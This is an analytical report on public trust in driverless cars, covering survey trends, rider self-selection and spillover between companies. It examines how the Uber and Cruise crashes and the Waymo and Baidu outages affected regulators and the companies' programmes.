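Over six years in which driver assistance became common and trust in it grew, trust in driverless cars fell. This also casts doubt on a common hope in the car industry that people who get used to a little automation will come to accept more. That hope had some support in AAA's first survey, in which drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them, according to Automotive Fleet. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) still calls lower-level automation "a critical pathway"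 to acceptance.

Familiarity may have raised trust somewhat, but less than bad news lowered it. Familiarity may also have taught drivers what the software gets wrong. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system would malfunction, and 81% had the same concern about Level 5. A driver can correct a lane-keeping error, which a passenger in a car without controls can't do.

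### What people believe about safety

In May 2026, YouGov asked American adults several questions closely resembling ones Pew had asked in 2017. The table combines Pew's results with those from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Answer | Pew, May 2017 | YouGov, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about driverless cars | 54% | 69% |
| Enthusiastic about their development | 40% | 32% |
| Would not want to ride in one | 56% | 55% |
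| Would want to, or already have | 44% | 36% |
| Widespread use would reduce deaths and injuries | 39% | 21% |
| Widespread use would increase them | 30% | 34% |

YouGov let people answer "not sure", which lowers some of its figures. On the question about deaths and injuries, 29% chose that answer. But even among people who gave a definite view, only 30% expected fewer casualties, compared with 39% in 2017. The two firms also recruit their respondents differently, so small differences in the table mean little.

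The share of people who would refuse a ride has hardly changed, despite two fatal crashes, the collapse of Cruise and hundreds of millions of miles driven by Waymo. Expectations about safety have got worse, though they should have improved if people were following Waymo's safety record.

YouGov also asked which was safer to ride in today, a driverless car or a car driven by an average person. Only 7% chose the driverless car, while 65% chose the average person. This helps explain why trust has not risen with the safety record. Most Americans think the cars are worse than human drivers, rather than better but not by enough.

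More publicity might persuade people who have not heard Waymo's figures, but people who doubt the figures would want independent ones.

When YouGov changed the wording of its question from the average person to "you", the share who thought the human-driven car was safer rose from 65% to 72%. The better-than-average effect predicts a rise, but this one is small. Most people already thought the average driver was safer, and their high opinion of their own driving adds little to that preference.

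Knowing more about the technology does not seem to increase confidence. JD Power found that 58% of consumers could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. Its confidence index, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying one, was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

Trust also depends on what is at stake. In JD Power's survey, 54% of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to collect food, but only 31% had high trust in one to transport children. A single figure for "trust in driverless cars" hides this difference, since the same person may sincerely trust a car to collect food and be afraid to ride in it.

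People can also distrust driverless cars without having seen many. Britain has had far fewer of them than the United States, yet Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities surveyed in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about the cars. Job losses worried Britons most, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. Safer cars would not address that concern, which 59% of people in the American survey named as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions.

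### Liking Waymo less and using it more

Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026). YouGov's continuous brand survey measures the two separately, so someone can report a bad impression of a company and still consider buying from it.

The rise in consideration and the worsening impressions of Waymo may also come from different people. If Waymo opens in a new city, some residents who had no reason to consider a robotaxi may start considering one. People elsewhere may hear only about recalls and incidents involving stopped school buses, and think less of the company.

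The worse impression of Waymo may partly reflect Americans' growing suspicion of AI in general in 2026, as well as the company's failures that year. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare Waymo's score with the scores of AI companies that had no accidents.

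The wider AI industry shows the same split between opinion and use. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the industry had declined since October 2025 while the number of people who said they used AI kept rising.

### What a ride changes

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026, of whom about 7% had taken a ride. Nearly 72% of those riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), which used a stricter measure, 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable.

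One explanation is that people's fear fades during a ride as they see the car stop for pedestrians and arrive without incident. The other is self-selection, meaning that people who were already comfortable were more likely to get in.

Self-selection could in principle account for the whole gap. Out of 1,000 typical adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey, the answers would look like this:

| | Comfortable riding alone | Not comfortable, or neutral | Total |
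|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Have not ridden | 195 | 735 | 930 |
| Total | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |

If riding changed nobody's mind, then about 20% of the comfortable people (50 of 245) took a ride, compared with less than 3% of the others (20 of 755). Comfortable people would have to be nearly eight times as likely to ride as the rest.

That difference is large but not implausible. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in a robotaxi as people aged 65 and over. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as people with some college education, and the richest households nearly four times as likely as the poorest. Younger, better-educated and richer people were also more comfortable with the cars. Some of these differences reflect where robotaxis operate and what they cost, but riders are still far from a random sample.

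Purchase data suggest the same. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who had adopted Waymo with 9,493 in the same markets who had never tried it. YipitData warns that the Waymo group were unusually heavy early adopters and do not represent the wider market.

Riding probably reassures some people, but one-time surveys can't show how many. To find out, researchers could recruit 2,000 people who had never ridden in a driverless car, give a random half of them vouchers for free rides, and survey everyone a few months later. Because only chance would decide who got a voucher, the two halves should be equally comfortable with driverless cars at the start.

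The researchers would need to compare everyone who got a voucher, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not get one. Comparing only the riders would bring self-selection back. If 33% of the voucher group and 21% of the others were comfortable at the end, the vouchers would have raised comfort by 12 percentage points. If 40% of the voucher group and nobody else had taken a ride, the effect on those who rode would be 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30 percentage points, assuming that a voucher changes people's minds only if they use it.

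A cheaper way to test how experience affects trust is to study robotaxis as they spread from city to city. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people who live where Waymo operates are more likely to accept the cars. But Waymo may have chosen cities that were already friendly to them. To account for this, researchers would need to survey a city before and after Waymo arrives, and compare the change with that in a similar city where Waymo has not yet opened.

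Few Los Angeles residents trust robotaxis to drive safely, even though the cars are already on their roads. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 county residents in the spring of 2026, only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the previous year. Without a survey from before the robotaxis arrived, it is unclear whether residents trusted them even less then.

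Some passengers trust a ride more because it has no driver. When the same residents were asked about harassment or crime, 23% rated driverless vehicles safe, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%.

Too few adults have ridden in automated vehicles for the experience to have much effect on national opinion yet. Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap in comfort between riders and others, it would have raised national comfort by less than 4 points, because only 7% of adults have ridden. A poll of 1,000 people could easily miss a change that small. Flat or falling trust in national polls is therefore compatible with a strong effect on individual riders.

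Riding in an automated car also doesn't seem to change some opinions. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, riders were about three times as likely as others to consider AI-powered transport more reliable and to support public investment in it. But about three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share wanted to be able to take control of the car if something went wrong. Riders were just as likely as others to want both. Companies therefore may not be able to count on satisfied passengers to oppose regulation.

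### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

People who hear that one driverless car has failed may also trust other companies' cars less. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied this kind of spillover in *Algorithmic Transference*, using failures in public services. Participants learned about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then judged another algorithm or person. They generalised more from the algorithm's failure.

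*Algorithmic Transference* attributes this to people thinking that AI systems resemble one another more than humans do. A clerk who miscalculates someone's benefits seems careless, whereas the same mistake by an algorithm seems to be evidence about algorithms in general. This reasoning is sound for two cars that run the same software, but weaker for cars from rival companies.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024), by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, tested whether immoral behaviour by one AI or human makes people think worse of others of the same kind. In the first of two experiments, participants who read about a misbehaving chatbot thought worse of all chatbots, and those who read about a misbehaving human assistant thought worse of human assistants to about the same degree. The second experiment gave the culprit a name and described it only as an AI or a human. Participants then thought worse of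 AIs in general, but not of humans in general. The name seems to have made people see the human, but not the AI, as an individual.

If this carries over to cars, a distinct brand may do little to protect a company from the effects of a rival's accident. But the evidence is indirect, because a chatbot that behaves immorally differs from a car that misjudges a pedestrian, and neither paper measured whether people would use a rival's product.

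It is reasonable for one company's failure to reduce trust in its rivals somewhat. In the invented example of a fleet with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, one failure raised that chance to about 18%. If there is a one-in-five chance that a rival's cars share the same strengths and weaknesses, and the two fleets otherwise have nothing in common, the rival's chance of a flaw should rise from 5% to about 8% (0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 5%). It would therefore be sensible for people to become somewhat more cautious about the rival, but they would be overgeneralising if they came to distrust both companies equally.

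Penmetsa and colleagues found that in March 2018 the negative share of tweets about Uber rose by 11 percentage points, from 19% to 30%, while the share for self-driving technology rose by 32 points. The Uber crash may have harmed the technology more than the company, but many tweets about Uber concern ordinary taxi rides, which would dilute the crash's effect on Uber's figure, and the Tesla crash that month also contributed to tweets about self-driving.

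AAA's surveys also point to some spillover in 2018, because drivers who became afraid after Uber's crash were answering a question about self-driving vehicles in general, not just Uber's. But the question didn't let them distinguish between companies, so a person who still trusted Waymo might have had to give the same answer as someone who trusted no company.

Trust in driver assistance and comfort with automated trains did not fall along with trust in driverless cars, which suggests that people don't lump all automation together. But the AAA Foundation had just explained the levels of automation to its respondents, and people who read about a crash in the news get no such explanation.

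To find out whether Cruise's crash hurt Waymo's reputation, researchers would need surveys that named both companies before and after October 2023. A continuous brand survey like YouGov's would work well if it covered both at the time. Waymo kept growing after Cruise's cars left the streets, but ride counts can't settle the question because some of its new passengers might have ridden with Cruise if it were still operating.

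## How two crashes ended two programmes: Uber and Cruise

Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, nearly 33 months after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Because the delays were so long, something other than public anger may have ended the programmes. The crashes may have exposed serious faults, the companies' behaviour may have made things worse, or their owners may have tired of the cost.

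### What Uber's software detected

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, on a Sunday night in March 2018. The test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 44 mph. Its radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the software made of her after that:

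| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
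| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of her movements. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects rather than one person walking steadily across the road. It also relied on what each type of object usually does to predict movement, and a bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along the lane. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

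The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then did not brake for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 60 feet during the delay. By then, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard in that situation. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

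If the system had recognised her when it first detected her, the car would have had plenty of room to stop. By a rough calculation, stopping from 44 mph within Uber's own braking limits takes about 135 feet, well under half the distance available.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to get both systems running together.

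### The safety driver and her employer

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies, but she was not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction.

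The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid hitting Herzberg or to make the crash less severe. The crash looks almost unavoidable in footage from the car's camera, which shows her emerging from near-darkness about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the footage suggests. In a police test, an officer driving slowly in the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

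The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash, but also blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit employed 254 test drivers in Tempe and had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017, two people had ridden in each test car. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars but left nobody to notice if the driver stopped paying attention.

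Uber had reason to expect that some drivers would break its phone policy. It caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it rarely checked the footage from inside the cars unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that it had ever checked footage of the driver in the crash.

In the year and a half before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Anyone who judged the programme by who was at fault would have thought it fairly safe. The fatal crash revealed much more about the software and the company than the earlier incidents had, so a strong reaction was reasonable.

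### How Uber's programme ended

Uber took all its test cars off public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later. Arizona did not adopt stricter rules for other companies, which was arguably too lenient. In 2019 the NTSB criticised the state for still having no process for reviewing companies' safety plans before they tested.

Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, at up to 25 mph and with two people in each car. Eleven months later, the cars were still confined to a one-mile loop.

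Even after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund agreed in April 2019 to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit. Uber sold the unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides, and Uber was under pressure to stop losing money. The unit had also been in trouble before the crash, since Uber had settled a lawsuit over Waymo's trade secrets only a month earlier.

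Uber stopped testing for nine months after the fatal crash. This probably put it further behind its competitors, which would have made the unit harder to keep when money ran short. But a year after the crash, the unit raised $1 billion, so public anger alone did not end the programme.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years' probation. She only partly fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash. But Uber had designed her job and removed the colleague who might have kept her alert.

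A federal bill that would have let carmakers produce driverless cars that did not meet existing vehicle standards had already stalled in the Senate months before the Tempe crash, which some accounts also blame for the bill's failure. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports that the House had passed its bill in September 2017 and a Senate committee had unanimously approved a similar one that October. Several senators then blocked the Senate bill over safety and security. After Herzberg's death, one of its sponsors argued that Congress should pass it quickly to ensure safe testing, but it expired when that Congress ended at the start of 2019. The crash may have made the senators who objected less willing to compromise.

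### The twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise was already on poor terms with officials when its crash happened. In August 2023, days after the California Public Utilities Commission let the company run a paid service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had no enforcement powers short of suspending or revoking a permit, but it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

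At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car moved off again at about 7 mph and dragged her roughly 20 feet, stopping when it detected something interfering with a wheel. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to park.

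The woman landed directly in front of the car, so the initial collision is weak evidence about Cruise's software. The dragging is much stronger evidence, because a human driver who had just hit someone would probably get out and look, or at least not drive forward without knowing where the person was. The fault affected the whole fleet, and Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to correct it.

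### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong with the company's disclosures. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission. An engineer worked out from the car's data that it had probably dragged the pedestrian, and told colleagues at 3:45 am. More than 100 employees attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed, before any of the official briefings.

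| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| News media, 2–3 October | A 21-second clip that ended at the impact | Nothing; it said the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office, 3 October | The full 45-second video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 3 October | A video that cut out before the dragging; the full version by upload that afternoon | Nothing in the meeting |
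| DMV and highway patrol, 3 October | Disputed; most Cruise staff recalled the full video, while the DMV said it ended at the first stop | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | The full video, up to six times | Confirmed it when they asked |
| Public Utilities Commission, 3 October | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Nothing |

Cruise planned to play the video for the officials and let it "speak for itself". Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss. But when the video played properly for the city agencies, a fire official and two Cruise employees who were seeing it for the first time noticed that the car had moved again. One of the employees described the moment as a "jolt of lightning". The plan's main weakness was therefore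 that Cruise stayed silent when the connection failed.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But one of its interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting had said afterwards "we dodged a bullet", because the officials hadn't noticed the dragging. The finding about intent deserves some caution because the firm's clients were the companies under scrutiny and it did not interview the regulators.

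The omission is harder to excuse in Cruise's written reports, because NHTSA requires a company to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. The reports Cruise filed one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging. The third report included it, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

Cruise's treatment of the press was more deliberate. On the morning of 3 October, its leaders discussed correcting their public statement and decided against it. For hours afterwards, staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and several outlets published this. The company's head of communications wrote, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press." Forbes revealed the dragging on 6 October, after a San Francisco supervisor described it to a reporter.

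Fear of a backlash helped cause this. The first news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the fire department's statement hadn't mentioned the Nissan. Executives wrote that they were "under siege" and focused on showing that a human driver had hit the woman first, which was true and worth saying. But they came to treat every other fact as a threat to that message. Although the coverage had been unfair about one part of the crash, their response gave people good reason to be suspicious about the rest.

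### The permits, the penalties and the money

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 on two grounds. It said the car's behaviour suggested that the fleet could not respond properly after an accident involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

Cruise might have avoided the suspension by being candid, as Quinn Emanuel implied by calling it a "self-inflicted wound". On the day after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the fleet. The department received the full video on 13 October but did not act for another 11 days, during which its officials accused the company of misleading them. But the safety ground for the suspension would have existed however honest Cruise had been, and NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16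 October into the crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. The law firm had studied what Cruise disclosed but had not assessed whether its cars were safe, so it could not judge how much each ground mattered.

An earlier case shows that the DMV could withdraw a permit even without a cover-up. In 2021 it quickly took away Pony.ai's driverless permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign. The California State Assembly mentions no concealment in that case. If Cruise had been candid, its suspension might have been shorter, but the DMV would probably still have imposed one.

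SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit. Two days after the DMV's order, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in states that had not ordered it to stop. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and 11 employees involved in the briefings had left by January.

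Cruise's later fines were small. It agreed to pay the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. That admission is hard to reconcile with the impression left by Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

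None of these fines threatened the company. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, 2026) puts Cruise's operating loss for 2023 at $3.48 billion, an average of $500,000 about every 75 minutes. The crash happened in October, so it can't explain all of that loss. Cruise was already running at a loss in the hope of growing fast, and the suspension stopped that growth.

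Cruise returned some cars to the road in 2024 with humans at the wheel, but it never regained its permit to run driverless cars in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis that December, citing the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. GM kept the technology for its driver-assistance system. Its explanation is believable, though a company explaining a failed investment has reason to talk about markets and leave out its own misconduct. Cruise had lost more than a year while Waymo grew, and catching up would have cost billions more.

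Most plausibly, Cruise lost its permit because of the fault and the concealment together, and General Motors then decided that a recovery was not worth the expense. Public anger probably contributed indirectly, by making it easier for officials to be strict and harder for Cruise to rebuild.

### Waymo in the same city

Waymo operated on the same streets as Cruise, under the same regulators, and faced the same local press and political opponents. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to refuse Waymo permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. Yet Waymo kept its permits after Cruise's crash. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

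Californian officials could easily have stopped both Cruise and Waymo, but they acted only against Cruise. This was reasonable because the two fleets ran different software and only Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Arizona had likewise suspended only Uber's testing in 2018. In both states, officials reacted against one company rather than against driverless cars in general.

But the comparison can't show which of Cruise's problems was decisive, because Waymo differed in several ways at once. Its cars had crashed less often than Cruise's in San Francisco, and its owner was willing to keep funding it. Waymo also hadn't had a comparable accident, so nobody knows what the DMV would have done if one of its cars had dragged someone and the company had explained everything the next morning.

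Uber lost permission to test in Arizona even though it stopped testing at once, cooperated with federal investigators and gave them detailed data from the car. So a company that causes a death through serious faults can face severe consequences even if it hides nothing afterwards. The two cases can't show that such crashes usually end programmes, since people remember Uber and Cruise because their programmes ended.

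### Whether disclosure softens a backlash

Testa and colleagues used Cruise's crash to study how a company's public statements affect opinion. They collected the 29 posts that Cruise published on X between October 2023 and June 2024, along with 433 comments on them. They classified each post by strategy, such as blaming others, justifying the company's actions or apologising, and used software to judge whether the comments were positive.

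About 59% of the comments were positive and 21% negative. Comments were positive in October, when Cruise mostly blamed the human driver and later justified its car's behaviour. After five months of silence, Cruise began posting again in March 2024, and comments turned negative in April. They turned positive again from mid-May, as Cruise wrote about improvements and new technology. None of the 29 posts counted as an apology. Testa and colleagues suggest that defensive messages can help at first when it is unclear who is to blame, though they say the associations they found do not prove cause.

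These results are a poor guide for a company that has just had a crash. Many people who comment on a robotaxi company's posts are probably enthusiasts. The software scored comments by matching their words against a list of emotional associations, which can count "I will never trust you" as an expression of trust. The results also include no comparison with a company that responded differently to a similar crash.

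Timing is a more serious problem. Cruise's first posts blamed the Nissan's driver and left out the dragging, so people who responded warmly had an incomplete account. The same approach was also undermining the DMV's confidence in Cruise, which mattered far more to the company's survival than replies on X. Testa and colleagues give more careful practical advice than their results might suggest. They tell companies to contact regulators quickly and to avoid assigning blame before the facts are clear.

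Medicine offers better data on disclosure, from a very different setting. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, investigating them and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. It continued to defend care it considered reasonable. A 2010 evaluation by Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The hospitals also resolved claims faster and spent less on them.

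This counts against the common fear that admitting mistakes necessarily leads to more lawsuits. It does not prove that disclosure caused the fall, because the evaluation had no comparison hospital and malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. The health system employed its doctors and ran its own insurance, so it could admit a mistake and settle without negotiating with outside doctors or insurers.

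The analogy between hospitals and robotaxi companies is weakest for public backlash. A hospital makes its disclosure mainly to the injured patient, and it can offer that patient an explanation and money. A robotaxi company can do the same for the person its car hit, but it has nothing comparable to offer the millions of others who hear about the crash. They want to know whether it could happen to them, and an honest answer may alarm them. If Cruise had announced on 3 October that its car had driven off with a woman underneath, trust would probably have fallen faster at first.

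The better argument for disclosure is that hiding a crash of this kind seldom works for long. Suppose Cruise would have been suspended for three months if it admitted the dragging, and for a year if it was caught hiding it. Staying silent would then reduce the expected suspension only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. On the morning Cruise decided not to correct its public statement, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and by that evening federal and city officials had the video or had watched it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

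## Official restrictions after failures that injured no one

Failures that injure nobody are a better test of whether officials respond to the hazard or to public anger than the Uber and Cruise crashes, in which a death and a serious injury gave officials an obvious reason to act. Officials who respond to the hazard should restrict the cars and roads where the failure could happen again, and lift the restrictions when somebody shows that the fault is gone, whereas restrictions driven by public anger should follow the publicity and fade with it, whether or not anyone has found the cause.

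### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This must be a count of crossings, because the city has far fewer signals than that. Waymo did not say how many crossings went wrong, so the total doesn't show whether the cars did well. If 1% went wrong, Waymo's cars would have blocked a junction about 70 times, enough to cause a jam in a city centre without working lights.

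When cars have to wait for a person's answer, a small overload can cause long delays. Suppose a remote team can handle 20 requests a minute and normally gets five, so hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue.

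Waymo's cars also got in one another's way. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment. According to the Stanford CIS commentary, clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

Waymo itself suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Fortune reported that rides resumed on Sunday evening. A call for a hearing followed, focused on what had failed and what Waymo would change. But officials did not change the company's permits, and at the end of January it began carrying passengers to San Francisco's airport, which the city owns.

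Pictures of the stalled cars were all over social media, so a lack of publicity can't explain the mild response. The nature of the hazard explains it better. The failure began with a power cut that Waymo didn't cause, and within three days the company had published an explanation and described a fix.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer checks should shorten queues but also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Officials who complain about a traffic jam may therefore push a company to accept a slightly higher risk of a collision, and nobody outside Waymo knows how large that extra risk is.

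Officials were less patient after a second episode. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion on 4 July 2026. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked state regulators to write new rules for driverless taxis during large events and emergencies.

### Wuhan and the freeze on permits

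Apollo Go's cars may have stopped in Wuhan because Baidu had designed them to stop when something went wrong. FintecDaily cites an industry insider who thought an unexpected condition had triggered a safety self-check, and who compared this with what Waymo's cars did in the blackout. Stopping is a sensible default for one driverless car that can't handle a situation, but it creates a new hazard when a hundred cars do it at once on busy roads.

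Some passengers got help much more easily than others. One saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out through a door that opened normally. In some other cars the emergency call did not work properly, and vehicles reportedly ran into the backs of stopped robotaxis, according to Electronic Times (2026), a South Korean newspaper. The police found no injuries, which may have been partly luck.

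Baidu stopped taking orders the next day throughout Wuhan, its largest fully driverless market, with a service area of 3,000 square kilometres. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities that had robotaxis or trials of them, and told local governments to review their programmes, according to The Star. Under the freeze on permits, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

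The freeze was an odd response to the hazard, because the cars most likely to stop together were already on the road, and outside Wuhan they kept running. A freeze does keep the problem from growing while inspectors look for it, and it disrupts service much less than sending every robotaxi in the country back to its depot. But it also held back companies whose cars may not have had the same weakness.

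The restriction also doesn't look like an attempt to calm the public, because it was unannounced and so couldn't reassure many people. The news came from unnamed sources, Reuters could not immediately verify it, and three ministries did not respond to questions. Officials may still have feared that people would blame them for the next failure, as participants did in the experiment by Pöllänen and colleagues.

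China resumed issuing permits in July. On 21 July, sixteen weeks after the cars stopped in Wuhan, the driving-software company Momenta announced that it could begin testing robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes the approval as part of a gradual restart, and *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported two days later that authorisations were back in force. Shenzhen had also recently revised its rules to sort its roads into tiers and encourage fully driverless tests.

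In October the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Regulators treat this stage as the last major test before full commercial service. At about the same time, a Volkswagen joint venture received a licence in Hefei to test Level 3 cars, in which a human must be ready to take over.

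Baidu's return to Wuhan was more cautious. In August, Apollo Go resumed service in outer districts but not in the crowded centre. Some passengers completed rides, while others, in Caidian district, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car. Restarting on quiet roads makes sense because the cars would block fewer people if they stopped again. But a city transport official had promised on 2 April that the findings of the investigation would be made public, and in early September Baidu had still not explained the fault. Residents could not tell whether engineers had fixed the cause or officials had just decided that enough time had passed.

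Baidu kept expanding abroad after the failure, while its service in Wuhan was still suspended. It worked with the Swiss company PostBus on road tests in June and began tests in London with Uber at the end of July. Foreign officials had less to fear, since a small trial can't block a city even if all the trial cars stop.

### Waymo on the freeway

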